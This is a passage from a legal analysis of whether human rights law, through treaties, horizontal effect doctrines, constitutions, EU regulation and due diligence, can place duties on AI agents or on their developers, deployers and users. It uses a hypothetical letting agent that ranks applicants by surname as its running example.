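The tribunal agreed to hear the counterclaim and rejected the idea that companies can never owe duties under international law. It cited the Universal Declaration, which denies any "State, group or person" a right to act with the aim of destroying the rights of others. However, it distinguished a duty to refrain from harm, which can bind a private party directly, from a duty to provide something, such as water for the residents. International law put the duty to supply water on Argentina, while the company's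 duty to do so came only from its contract, so the counterclaim failed.

The distinction fits the letting case fairly well. The applicants claim only that the company must not sort them by surname or collect their private data, not that it must house them. But the passage about acts *aimed* at destroying rights would fit poorly, because the company aimed only to fill its flats. An arbitral award also binds only the parties to it, so a court elsewhere could use the reasoning in *Urbaser* but is free to ignore it.

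### The draft business treaty

A binding treaty could settle the matter for companies. The UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to draft one in 2014, on a proposal from Ecuador and South Africa. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty* lists five drafts between 2018 and 2023. The working group held three rounds of consultations in April and May 2026 and scheduled its twelfth session for 12 to 16 October in Geneva. The chair plans to issue a revised draft in 2027.

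There is still interest in a treaty. CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), by a network of Catholic development organisations, counted 63 participating states in October 2025. But the disagreements are fundamental. ESCR-Net, a campaign network that favours a strong treaty, reports in *UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (2026) that business representatives opposed binding obligations for companies in April 2026. They also opposed covering value chains, meaning the suppliers and other firms involved in making and selling a product. In its account of the May talks, ESCR-Net quoted a campaigner who described contributions from Saudi Arabia, Japan, the United Kingdom and Russia as defensive.

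Before the October session, CIDSE (2026) listed access to remedies and accountability across value chains among the points negotiators had not sufficiently addressed. There is also no agreed body to hear complaints. In *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, Huruy (2026) reported for the Swiss newspaper *Le Courrier* that the idea of an international tribunal for multinational companies had come up in the talks and was gaining ground in Geneva.

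Even if states adopted the treaty, it would place most of its duties on them. The operative articles of the 2023 draft would require each state to regulate companies and make them liable under national law, the indirect method that Knox found to be usual. The 2021 draft defined business activities to include those that a person or company undertakes "by electronic means". Under such a definition, the letting agent's work would be part of the company's business, and the treaty would not deal with the agent separately.

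### Testing an AI agent against the others

International law can place duties on individuals, armed groups and companies partly because they can all do serious harm, understand and follow rules, and lose something if they are sanctioned.

An AI agent can do harm, as when the letting agent's ranking denied about 18 people a viewing. But unlike rebels, who hold a town against the government's will, the agent gets its power from the letting company, which assigned its task and can withdraw it at any time.

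Whether an agent can understand and follow a rule depends on what counts as understanding. A present-day agent can read the Covenant's ban on discrimination, explain it and apply it to a list of applicants. If the agent applies rules reliably, this may be enough under a practical test like that of the 1977 protocol, which requires a group to be able to implement the rules. It is not clearly enough for criminal law. The Rome Statute excuses people whose mental illness destroys their capacity to appreciate that their conduct is unlawful, and the Nuremberg judges looked for a moral choice. An agent that gives the correct answer about discrimination may not have made a moral choice, and there is no agreed way to tell whether it has.

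The comparison between AI agents and people or companies is weakest on sanctions. Courts can imprison a person and fine a company. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, an international criminal court, fined a newspaper company €6,000 for contempt. An AI agent usually owns nothing, so its deployer would pay any fine. People can shut down or retrain an agent, but it is doubtful that the law would recognise this as punishment.

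### People inside and people outside

The comparison with companies and armed groups is limited in the same way for all three features. The law places the duty on the organisation, but the duty works because people inside the organisation can be persuaded, shamed or punished. A company has no mind of its own either, but nobody has to settle whether it "understands" a judgment against it, because its directors read the judgment and can change the firm's policy, dismiss a manager and pay the damages. A rebel group complies when its commanders give different orders.

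Unlike a company, an AI agent has no people inside it. The people who can change its behaviour are its developer, deployer and user, who are separate from it and could bear duties themselves. The fact that companies are artificial and owe duties is therefore not enough to show that software can owe them too. One would also have to show that the software responds to the duty by itself, or that binding it puts pressure on those people that binding them directly would not.

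This does not rule out a legal duty on the agent. Sweden could have claimed for Bernadotte's death because he was its national, and in the *Reparation* opinion the court saw no reason why the UN should not have a claim as well. More than one party can therefore have a role in the same wrong. But the court also tied legal status to the needs of the community, and it is hard to see a need to give an agent that status when the letting company using it is present, solvent and able to change its instructions. The need would be clearer if an agent kept running after its deployer had dissolved, or if nobody could establish who had deployed it.

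## Would the horizontal effect of rights reach an AI agent?

Some constitutions, and parts of European law, do give rights horizontal effect between private parties. It takes three forms:

- Indirect horizontal effect: a court decides the case under ordinary private law but reads that law in the light of the right.
- Direct horizontal effect: the claimant sues a private party on the right itself.
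- Positive obligations: the claimant complains that the state failed to protect her from a private party.

In the letting case, the applicants could use the first two against the letting company and the last against the state. None of them works against the agent, because nobody can sue it.

### Indirect effect: Lüth

In 1950 Erich Lüth, the head of Hamburg's press office, urged cinemas and the public to boycott a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süss*. The new film's producer and distributor won an injunction against Lüth under section 826 of the German Civil Code, which makes people liable for intentionally harming others in a way that offends good morals. Lüth complained that the injunction infringed his freedom of expression. But his opponents were two companies, and the basic rights in the German constitution chiefly protect citizens against the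 state.

In *Lüth* (*BVerfGE* 7, 198, 1958), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for Erich Lüth. It held that the basic rights also form an "objective system of values" that influences the whole legal system, including private law.

A German judge in a private dispute therefore starts with the governing rule of private law and asks whether a basic right affects how to read it. Rights usually matter when the rule contains an open-ended term such as "good morals", which doesn't supply its own standard. The judge then weighs the rights on both sides and applies the rule as she has interpreted it. She has the duty to consider the right because a court is a public authority. If she ignores the right, the loser can complain to the Constitutional Court about her judgment, which is an act of the state.

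The dispute itself remains one of private law. Lüth used his right only as a defence against the film companies' claim. The applicants need more than a defence, because they want a remedy for something a company did to them.

### The stadium ban

In 2018 the same court considered when a private party must treat people equally. In 2006 a sixteen-year-old Bayern Munich supporter was in a group of fans involved in a fight after a match in Duisburg. The Duisburg club banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008. Prosecutors dropped their case against him, but the club kept the ban without hearing his side.

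The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the fan, but its *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018) explained what the club owed him. People are in principle free to choose whom they contract with, and the constitution imposes no general duty of equal treatment on them. Such a duty can arise when an organiser opens an event to a large audience without distinguishing between individuals, and exclusion considerably affects someone's ability to take part in social life. The organiser then needs a factual reason to exclude anyone. It must also make reasonable efforts to investigate, normally hear the person before excluding them, and give reasons on request. Here, a well-founded concern about future trouble was a sufficient reason.

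The Duisburg club had acted as agent for the German football association, the league and the other Bundesliga clubs, so one club's decision shut the fan out everywhere. An AI agent that screens tenants for many landlords could have a similar reach. But the club was a legal person, and the fan could sue it.

The letting company only partly meets these conditions. It advertises its flats to everyone but picks a tenant for each, whereas a stadium admits almost anyone with a ticket. But housing matters more than football, and the court listed the importance of a service and the disparity between the parties among the factors that can strengthen the effect of rights. The court did not decide whether the constitution's specific ban on discrimination by race or origin demands more of private parties than the general principle of equality.

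German applicants would not have to resolve this, because the General Equal Treatment Act already prohibits ethnic discrimination in access to housing. BUG's *Discrimination based on ethnic origin by a real estate agent*, a case summary from an anti-discrimination organisation, describes a recent case under the act that closely resembles the letting case. A woman applied for viewings through an online form, giving the same income, employment status and household size each time but different names. She was repeatedly rejected when she used non-German names and received offers when she used names such as "Schmidt". On 29 January 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, found sufficient indications of ethnic discrimination. The estate agent had to pay her €3,000, according to tuenews (2026), a local news service.

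The court held that estate agents can be liable as well as owners. If a landlord replaces an estate agent with an AI agent, the software may sort applicants the same way, but a rejected applicant has one fewer party to sue.

### Direct effect: Egenberger and Bauer

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has gone further with a few rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2012 Vera Egenberger, who did not belong to a church, applied for a job with a Protestant organisation that required church membership (Siebold, 2025, *Holy Orders or Higher Law?*). She got no interview, and German law gave churches wide freedom to set such conditions.

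In *Egenberger*, the CJEU (2018) held that the Charter's ban on religious discrimination is "sufficient in itself" to give people a right they can rely on in disputes with each other in a field covered by EU law. National judges must interpret their own law to fit this right if they can, or else set the conflicting law aside.

The court applied the same reasoning to holiday pay later that year. Two German workers had died before taking all their paid leave. Their widows claimed payment for the unused days, one from the city of Wuppertal and the other from a private employer, but German law cancelled the entitlement at death. In *Bauer*, the CJEU (2018) held that Article 51 of the Charter does not prevent the right to paid leave from binding a private employer. Article 51 is addressed to EU bodies and to member states when they implement EU law, but it does not deal with whether private individuals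 must comply with the Charter. The court added that the right to paid leave entails "by its very nature, a corresponding obligation on the employer".

These judgments, together with a summary of the case law by Mast and Ollig (2023), in *The Lazy Legislature*, suggest that a claimant can rely on a Charter provision against a private party if it meets four conditions:

- EU law covers the field, usually because the EU has legislated on it.
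- The provision contains a right and not merely a principle for lawmakers to follow.
- The right is mandatory and complete enough for a court to apply without further legislation.
- The right can, by its nature, place a duty on a private party.

Frantziou, in *The Horizontal Effect of the Charter*, counted only three provisions that had met the conditions for horizontal effect by May 2020: non-discrimination, fair working conditions and effective judicial protection. Provisions on disability, consultation of workers and consumer protection had failed to meet them. Mast and Ollig add that the court has so far used direct effect only where a member state had not properly carried out an EU directive.

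The claim about the ranking would probably succeed on these conditions. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin in the same sentence as religion. EU directives and regulations can bring a matter within the Charter, according to the European e-Justice Portal, the EU's website on legal matters. The relevant law here is the EU's race equality directive, which covers housing. It is one of four directives on which the German act is based, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026), a government bill to amend the act. If German law left a gap, the applicants could therefore rely on Article 21 against the company.

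A right with direct effect can still be outweighed by another right. A German labour court awarded Egenberger compensation, but the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the award in favour of the church employer in September 2025, as osna.fm's *Religious Employers Gain Ground in Discrimination Case* reported. Verfassungsblog's *Egenberger* (2025) describes the decision as conciliatory and says it avoided an unnecessary conflict with the CJEU. In March 2026 the CJEU ruled that a Catholic association could not dismiss an employee solely because she had left the church. According to Agence Europe's *A Catholic association cannot dismiss an employee solely because she has left*, the court again called for a "fair balance" between church autonomy and the worker's right. The letting company would have a weaker case for treating a tenant differently because of their surname, since it has no religious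 creed to protect.

Article 21 provides that discrimination "shall be prohibited" without specifying who must refrain, so its wording alone does not exclude software. The obstacle is the rest of the test. The CJEU refers to disputes between individuals, and in *Bauer* an employer had a duty to pay that matched the widow's right. The letting agent is not a party to any tenancy and has no flats to offer, so the duty that matches an applicant's right falls on the company.

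### How far the two forms differ

Some German scholars doubt that direct and indirect effect really differ, because a judge decides how the right applies in both and will reach the same result if she weighs the same interests. Wróblewska (2025) finds this criticism convincing in *Do We Need the Concept of Drittwirkung to Protect Fundamental Rights*, a history of the German doctrine. Scholars also disagree about which label applies. Mast and Ollig treat *Egenberger* as direct effect, whereas Wischmeyer (2023) calls it indirect in *Fundamental Rights Obligations of Private Platform Operators*, a legal opinion for a German civil rights group.

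The German court has itself come close to abandoning the distinction. In 2011 it considered whether the partly state-owned company that runs Frankfurt airport could ban demonstrations there. It held that the company had to respect freedom of assembly, and wrote that a private party's duties may "approach or even equal" those of the state. In 2015 it allowed a demonstration on a square in Passau owned by a private company.

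These rulings suggest that what a private party does can matter more than what it is. One could argue that an AI agent that controls access to most of a city's flats should owe duties because of that function. But the owners of the airport and the square also controlled the property and could appear in court. Landlords who use an agent would still own the flats, so the rulings provide a stronger basis for imposing duties on them than on the agent.

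### Positive obligations: the state as defendant

Claimants at the European Court of Human Rights can complain only about states. The court has still dealt with a good deal of private conduct, because the European Convention on Human Rights, like the Covenant, gives states a duty to protect.

The leading case is *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985). A man had raped a sixteen-year-old girl with a mental disability at the private home where she lived. Dutch law required the victim herself to file a complaint before the relevant offence could be prosecuted. She was unable to do so, and her father could not do it for her. The Strasbourg court held that the Netherlands had violated her right to respect for private life, because a civil claim for damages was not enough protection against something so serious and the criminal law did not protect someone in her position.

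*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) applied the same principle to monitoring at work. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a messaging account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded what he wrote on it, including intimate messages to his fiancée, and then dismissed him for using the internet privately. Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. By eleven votes to six, the Strasbourg judges found that those courts had not properly protected his private life. They should have considered:

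- whether he had been warned of the monitoring, and of its extent, in advance
- how far the employer intruded
- what legitimate reasons it had
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the consequences were for him
- whether he had adequate safeguards.

If a court considered the same points in the letting case, the company would do badly. Nobody warned the applicants that an agent would search other websites for their personal data, and the company could have asked them for the information it needed. The company might object that an employer has continuing authority over staff that a landlord does not have over applicants. The distinction is fair, but it makes the data collection harder to justify, because the company had no workplace to supervise.

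The nature of the wrongdoer matters less here than in the other two forms. The court examines whether the state's laws and judges gave adequate protection, and that protection can be inadequate whether a man, a company or a program caused the harm. In *X and Y*, Dutch law already prohibited what the man had done, but a rule about who could complain prevented a prosecution. If national law prohibited what an AI agent did but left the victim with nobody to sue, she could argue that the state had left a similar gap.

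Even if she won, the agent would owe her nothing. The state could close the gap by making deployers liable for everything their agents do, and the Convention would not require it to make agents liable too. Her remedy might also be slow and small. Bărbulescu waited ten years after his dismissal for the final judgment. The court awarded him legal costs but no damages, because it regarded finding a violation as sufficient compensation for his distress.

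### Constitutions that name private parties

Some constitutions bind private parties expressly, so the choice of words determines whether they could include software.

Under section 8(2) of South Africa's 1996 constitution, a right can bind "a natural or a juristic person", depending on the nature of the right and of the duty it imposes. In *Juma Musjid* (2011), the country's Constitutional Court held that a private trust that owned the land under a school had a duty not to impair the pupils' right to basic education. Section 9(4) prohibits any "person" from discriminating unfairly. The letting company is a juristic person and could easily avoid sorting people by surname, so both sections cover it.

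An AI agent is not a natural person, and South African law does not currently treat it as a juristic one. But the constitution does not define "juristic person", so if parliament passed a law giving AI agents that status, section 8(2) could bind them without a constitutional amendment.

Article 20 of Kenya's 2010 constitution provides that the Bill of Rights "binds all State organs and all persons". Under a separate article, "person" includes a company, an association or another body of persons, whether incorporated or not, and under another, "includes" means "includes, but is not limited to". The definition is therefore open-ended, and a lawyer could at least argue that it covers AI agents. The argument is weak, because every example listed is an organisation of people, and an AI agent has no members.

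Article 20 also gives "every person" the rights in the Bill, not only the duties, as far as the nature of each right allows. If a Kenyan court called an AI agent a person in order to bind it, the agent's lawyers could claim rights for it in a later case. South Africa's constitution likewise gives juristic persons the rights that suit their nature.

In India, the rule comes from a court decision, *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), which arose after a minister called a gang rape a political conspiracy. A majority of the Supreme Court held that people can enforce the rights in Articles 19 and 21 of the constitution against "persons other than the State or its instrumentalities". Those rights include freedom of speech, life and personal liberty, and the court held in 2017 that Article 21 also protects privacy. Justice Nagarathna disagreed, arguing that most such claims should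 rest on ordinary law.

Article 21 provides that no person shall be deprived of life or liberty except under a procedure established by law. It names the rights-holder but not the duty-bearer, so it is more open to new duty-bearers than the South African text. However, the majority identified the duty-bearers as "persons", which raises the same difficulty for software. The applicants could use the ruling against the company over its collection of their data. It would help them less with the ranking, because Articles 19 and 21 do not deal with equality.

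A constitution doesn't always need express wording for its rights to bind private parties. *How to Tame the 'Digital' Shrew* (2025), a book chapter on rights and online platforms, cites Ireland as a country whose constitution commits itself to direct horizontal effect. The sentence it quotes contains promises only by "the State", but Irish judges have applied constitutional rights between private parties since 1965.

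### EU laws that refer to the Charter

EU lawmakers have recently begun to write the Charter into companies' duties. Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires a provider to act in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" when it uses its terms of service to restrict what users may do. It must also have due regard to users' fundamental rights "as enshrined in the Charter". A 2021 regulation on terrorist content requires similar care of companies that host users' posts. Mast and Ollig identify these as the first EU laws to state explicitly that the Charter's rights bind private actors in some way.

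It is unclear how much Article 14(4) adds. Wischmeyer argues that ordinary EU legislation cannot extend the Charter, which ranks above it, so the article only confirms duties that providers already had. He sees these as similar to the duties the German Federal Court of Justice imposed on Facebook in 2021. Facebook needed an objective reason to remove a post or suspend an account, and had to make reasonable efforts to establish the facts, which could include hearing the user.

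Mast and Ollig discuss a different criticism, that lawmakers who merely point to fundamental rights are being lazy. Lawmakers are supposed to turn broad rights into specific rules, and here they leave much of that work to the companies. Mast and Ollig do not think this makes the technique unlawful, but the criticism matters in practice for AI agents. An engineer can test whether an agent hears a user before suspending an account, but testing whether it has shown "due regard" to freedom of expression is much harder.

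The Digital Services Act expressly covers automated moderation, since the policies a provider must explain to users include "algorithmic decision-making and human review". If an AI agent deletes a post, the provider still bears the duty. The letting company is probably not a provider in this sense, because it offers its own flats. A website that hosts advertisements from many landlords might be one, and Article 14(4) would then apply when it decides to remove a listing or an account.

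The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is more useful to the applicants. It places most duties on the "controller", the person or body that "determines the purposes and means" of using personal data. The letting agent chose some of the means when it decided to search other websites, but the definition covers a natural or legal person, a public authority, an agency or "other body". The company set the purpose and put the agent to work, so it is the obvious controller. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same list of persons and bodies to define a deployer, which must in certain cases assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

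### No capacity to be sued

A defendant must be legally capable of being a party to a lawsuit. In Germany, section 50 of the Code of Civil Procedure says that anyone with legal capacity can be a party. People and companies have legal capacity, but software does not. If a rejected applicant sued the AI letting agent, the court would dismiss the claim as inadmissible before considering whether the ranking was discriminatory.

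Lack of capacity would also defeat a claim against the agent for breach of contract, so the problem is not specific to human rights. Horizontal effect cannot give the agent capacity, because both its indirect and direct forms presuppose two parties already before the court. Indirect effect changes how a judge reads a rule between those parties, and direct effect gives one a claim against the other.

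Suing the company avoids the problem, as long as the law treats the ranking as the company's act. It should do so here, because the company used the agent to decide whom to invite. A claim under the EU's race equality directive would not fail just because the company never mentioned names, since the directive also covers unjustified practices that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage.

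### Should courts extend the doctrine?

*How to Tame the ‘Digital’ Shrew* argues that a right can always gain new duty-bearers. It follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that rights come before duties, so changed circumstances can create new duties under an old right. The chapter applies this idea to social media platforms, whose power over speech and privacy can resemble a government's.

German law supports this emphasis on power. Wróblewska explains that the Constitutional Court gives rights more weight in private law as the inequality between the parties grows. An applicant who needs a home has little bargaining power against a large letting company, and even less if she does not know how it chose among applicants.

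AI agents add the problem of scale. Suppose an applicant with a foreign name approaches ten landlords and has a 12% chance of a viewing from each, as in the letting case. If the landlords decide independently, she has about a 72% chance of at least one viewing. If all ten use the same agent and it ranks her the same way every time, her chance remains 12%, so the harm is much greater than any one landlord's decision would suggest.

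This is a good reason to extend duties beyond the individual landlord, but it supports extending them to the agent's developer more than to the agent, because the developer can correct the ranking for all ten landlords at once. Courts have mostly applied horizontal effect between parties who deal with each other, such as a club and a fan or an employer and a worker, and the developer may never have heard of the applicant. Applying the doctrine to the developer would therefore extend it, though less than making software a defendant would.

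Other recent writing on AI also tends to assign responsibility to people and companies. Einvág (2025), in *The Fundamental Rights Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that constitutional guarantees must protect individuals from corporations and "AI-driven systems". But in discussing liability, he considers manufacturers, developers and users. He cites the Hungarian scholar Sándor Udvary, who holds that there is always a human will behind AI because the system pursues a goal set by its operator. Udvary's claim holds for the letting agent's goal, but less so for its method, which nobody at the company chose.

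*How to Tame the ‘Digital’ Shrew* gives an example in which the human part is easier to see. Robot vacuum cleaners made by iRobot took pictures inside testers' homes, and people leaked an image of a tester on a toilet, which ended up on Facebook. If an AI agent had both taken and posted the picture, the victim would have to look further back, to whoever gave the agent access to the camera and the account.

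Critics of horizontal effect have long objected that it is vague, because basic rights are broad and often conflict. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a German constitutional scholar who later became a judge of the Constitutional Court, called the "objective order of values" a "formula for concealing judicial decision-making". Critics also worry that constitutional judges will end up retrying ordinary disputes. Frantziou describes another objection, that human rights lose their special status if they cover every matter of material welfare.

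These objections have some force against a broad duty on companies to respect all rights in everything their agents do. They are much weaker in the letting case, where the legislature has already banned ethnic discrimination, so the judge does not have to invent a standard. The German court has also limited its own role by intervening only when civil courts fundamentally misunderstand a right.

The other main objection is private autonomy, the idea that people should be free to choose their friends, customers and tenants without justifying each choice to a judge. This protects the letting company to some extent, but an AI agent has no private life or property of its own. In the stadium case, the judges weighed the fan's right to equal treatment against the club's property rights. If the AI agent were the defendant, it would have no rights to weigh against the applicant's. To be fair, a judge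 would have to consider the company's freedom to choose its tenants, and would then be deciding the company's case.

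## What does human rights due diligence require of those who build and deploy agents?

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting its harm to human rights. It is an attempt to catch problems before they reach a court, because by the time a court hears a rejected rental applicant's claim, somebody else is living in the flat. The people and companies behind an AI agent, not the agent itself, are responsible for all of this work.

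The standard version of human rights due diligence is in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed. The Principles apply to every company, whatever its size or sector, and to all internationally recognised human rights. Lawmakers have since made parts of this voluntary due diligence binding, but for far fewer companies.

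### From policy to remedy

A company begins with a public commitment to respect human rights, which its most senior people must approve. It must then apply that commitment in its daily operations, including in the targets that determine staff pay. A letting company that promises equal treatment but pays its managers only for filling flats quickly has not done this. According to Shany, some major AI companies have human rights policies so general that they do not specify which norms apply to their products, or how.

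Due diligence in the strict sense consists of four further steps:

- Assessment: the company identifies the people it might harm and the rights at stake, before an activity starts and at regular intervals afterwards. It should consult those people directly if it can.
- Action: it gives someone the authority and budget to deal with the findings, and changes what it does.
- Tracking: it checks whether the change worked, using figures as well as feedback from the people concerned.
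- Communication: it gives outsiders enough information to judge its response.

If the company finds that it has caused or contributed to harm anyway, it should provide a remedy or cooperate in one.

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, gives examples of companies that apply these steps to AI. The clothing group H&M puts its AI projects through a checklist and regularly reviews each product after release. In Spain, the delivery company Just Eat signed a collective agreement in 2021 that created a commission to supervise changes to its algorithms.

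A company may include human rights due diligence in its ordinary risk management, but only if it considers risks to other people as well as its own exposure to lawsuits and bad publicity. The letting company would start by assessing whether an agent that can read applicants' names treats all applicants alike.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company must do about a harm depends on its part in it. The Guiding Principles distinguish three forms of involvement:

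- Causing: the company's own acts or omissions bring about the harm. It must stop or prevent the harm, and help to remedy any that has occurred.
- Contributing: the company adds to a harm that another party brings about. It must end its contribution, use its leverage to reduce the rest as far as possible, and help with the remedy.
- Direct link: the company has not contributed, but a business partner's harm is connected to its operations, products or services. It must try to prevent or reduce the harm, but need not provide a remedy itself.

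Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A company with too little leverage can try to gain more by offering incentives or working with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing any harm this would cause.

The boundary between contributing to a harm and being linked to it determines who has to help with the remedy. The Guiding Principles don't define this boundary precisely. In 2017, in comments on a discussion paper by a group of banks, Ruggie described a continuum. A company's position depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about the harm, and how well it tried to prevent it.

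In the original letting case, the company owned the flats and ran the agent. To separate the roles, suppose instead that the company manages the flats for a landlord and bought the agent from a developer.

The letting company, as deployer, causes the harm and is not just linked to it. A direct link runs through a business relationship with another entity, but the agent is a tool that the company uses in its own work. Deployers sometimes try to pass responsibility on. The Working Group cites Spain's national football league, which regulators fined over an alleged failure to assess data protection risks before it introduced biometric identification in stadiums. The league replied that it was not responsible for processing the data.

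The developer's role is harder to classify. If it advertised the agent for choosing tenants and never tested it with different applicant names, it contributed to the harm. If it sold a general-purpose agent, tested it reasonably well and told customers not to let it rank people without checks, it is probably only linked to the harm. It would move towards contributing if it received complaints and changed nothing.

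The landlord who only hired the letting company is linked too. A landlord who asked for tenants who would "fit in", or who saw the viewing figures and renewed the contract anyway, has arguably contributed.

| Party | Likely involvement | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting company (deployer) | Causes the harm | Restrict the agent to information that applicants supply; test it on identical applications under different names; consult tenants' groups | Compare viewing rates regularly; stop the ranking if they diverge; offer rejected applicants a remedy |
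| Developer | Contributes, or is linked if it tested the agent and set limits | Test foreseeable uses for bias; document the limits; give customers logs and controls | Gather results from all customers; correct the agent for all of them; help with the remedy if it contributed |
| Landlord | Linked, or contributes if it encouraged or tolerated the harm | Ask how the company selects tenants; put equal treatment in the contract | Ask for the figures; press for changes; consider another company |

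A landlord with ten flats will not have a human rights department, and Principle 14 allows smaller businesses to use simpler procedures. But a small business that can do severe harm has to take measures that match the severity of that harm.

### Severity and the 36,000 viewings

A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe. Severity depends on a harm's scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (the limits on restoring those people to their previous situation). It does not depend on probability, so an unlikely harm can still be severe.

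The letting agent's viewing rates, 12% for applicants with foreign names and 30% for the others, give a selection ratio of 12/30, or 0.4. That is half of 0.8, the threshold below which American regulators have long treated a ratio as a rough sign of discrimination in hiring.

The ratio is the same whether the agent handles two hundred applications or two million, so it does not measure scope. Measuring scope requires the gap of 18 percentage points, multiplied by the number of applications. Suppose 200 landlords each run the agent themselves, on 1,000 applicants with foreign names. At 12%, these 200,000 applications lead to 24,000 viewings, which is 36,000 fewer than the 60,000 they would have led to at 30%.

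This loss is measured against the rate for other applicants. If the landlords had only a fixed number of viewings to give, equal treatment would also have lowered the other group's rate. With equal numbers of applicants in each group, both rates would have been 21%, and applicants with foreign names would have had 42,000 viewings, making their loss 18,000. Either way, the number of people affected is smaller than the number of viewings lost, because one person can lose several.

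Each landlord would find at most 180 lost viewings in its own records. A landlord with 20 applicants in each group might find two viewings for one group and six for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developer is best placed to see the pattern across all 200 landlords, if its contracts let it collect the results. It therefore has the strongest reason to treat the problem as urgent, even though each landlord is more directly involved.

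The collection of personal data has a wider scope than the ranking because the agent searched for information about everybody. If the groups were equal in size, that covers 400,000 applications. Its scale is harder to judge, because looking up someone's job on a professional networking site is a minor intrusion, but finding a health condition in an old forum post is not.

Some harms are only partly remediable. The company can invite a rejected applicant to the next viewing, but it cannot give her a flat that someone else has moved into. It can delete the data it holds, but not copies that have gone elsewhere. Developers can also take account of how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed when they train a model, by penalising severe harms more heavily than minor ones.

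### What the UN asks of buyers and governments

The Working Group's report deals with those who buy and use AI without developing it, and draws on written submissions from more than 75 governments, companies, civil society organisations and academics. In the group's view, many companies had only begun to work out how the AI they used affected people's rights, so it recommended that they start by finding out which AI systems they and their business partners run. This can be difficult, because a letting company, for example, may not know that its property software now contains an agent.

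The Working Group also treats buying as a source of leverage, because a customer can make documentation and cooperation with remedies conditions of the purchase. In high-risk settings, the group would put algorithmic transparency ahead of trade secrets. One landlord is unlikely to influence a large AI developer, but two hundred who use the same product have a better chance, and they can warn each other when one finds a problem.

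According to the report, some companies now use AI for due diligence itself, such as screening suppliers. The report accepts this as a starting point but says companies cannot outsource their responsibility. A letting company that used a second agent to check the first would still have to talk to tenants.

The Working Group concentrated on "narrow AI", meaning systems built for a specific task, so its advice is of limited use for agents that take on many kinds of task. The UN human rights office came closer to addressing such agents in a report on states' duties. The report appeared on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, and recommended due diligence that could capture the indirect and cumulative effects of several agents.

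The report's main legal argument is that due diligence is already an obligation of states as well as a procedure for companies. In *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a commentary from the University of Valladolid, García Salamanca traces the report's reasoning to two old disputes. In *Trail Smelter*, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged land in the United States. In *Corfu Channel*, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Both cases concerned what a state must do about harm arising on its own territory, and the report applies this idea to AI.

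Under this standard, a state must address risks that it knew or should have known about. Researchers have documented algorithmic bias so thoroughly that a government can no longer claim it was unforeseeable. The city housing office would therefore have trouble defending itself by saying that nobody suspected the agent would use names. The report also applies a precautionary principle, under which an office that cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks in a sensitive area such as welfare may have to do without the system. García Salamanca thinks this in effect requires the state to show that deployment is safe, instead of requiring individuals to prove harm.

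The duty extends to private business. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by a digital policy project, explains that states must regulate developers, deployers, data brokers and infrastructure providers. Regulators should be able to order independent audits in riskier settings.

This is a persuasive reading of existing law, but a report to the Human Rights Council does not bind anyone by itself. García Salamanca points out that the report proposes no way to make an unwilling or unequipped state comply. Lack of expertise is an obstacle even for willing governments. Sanchez-Graells argues in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that states cannot regulate AI purchasing effectively without enough capacity. A housing office with no one able to question the seller's claims could complete an assessment and learn very little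 from it.

### The binding rules in late 2026

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, turns much of the Guiding Principles into law. The EU then cut it back through a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, which became law in early 2026. The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It also covers foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. The amendments removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability as well. Companies have until July 2029 to comply.

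A few landlords and the largest technology companies are big enough for the directive to apply, but even for them it fits AI agents poorly. It covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". The chain includes suppliers, but downstream it includes only partners that distribute, transport or store the company's products. A developer would therefore have to look into conditions at the contractors who label its training data, but probably not into what customers do with its agent, such as a landlord who uses it to choose tenants. One could argue that careless design is part of the developer's own operations, in which case the directive would cover some of the harm that occurs when customers use the agent.

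The directive's list of rights includes privacy but mentions unequal treatment only in employment. Discrimination in housing would be covered only through a residual clause, which can extend the directive to other treaty rights if the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act deals with AI directly. It requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The deployer must set out:

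- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

It then notifies the regulator of the results. The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of this kind to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

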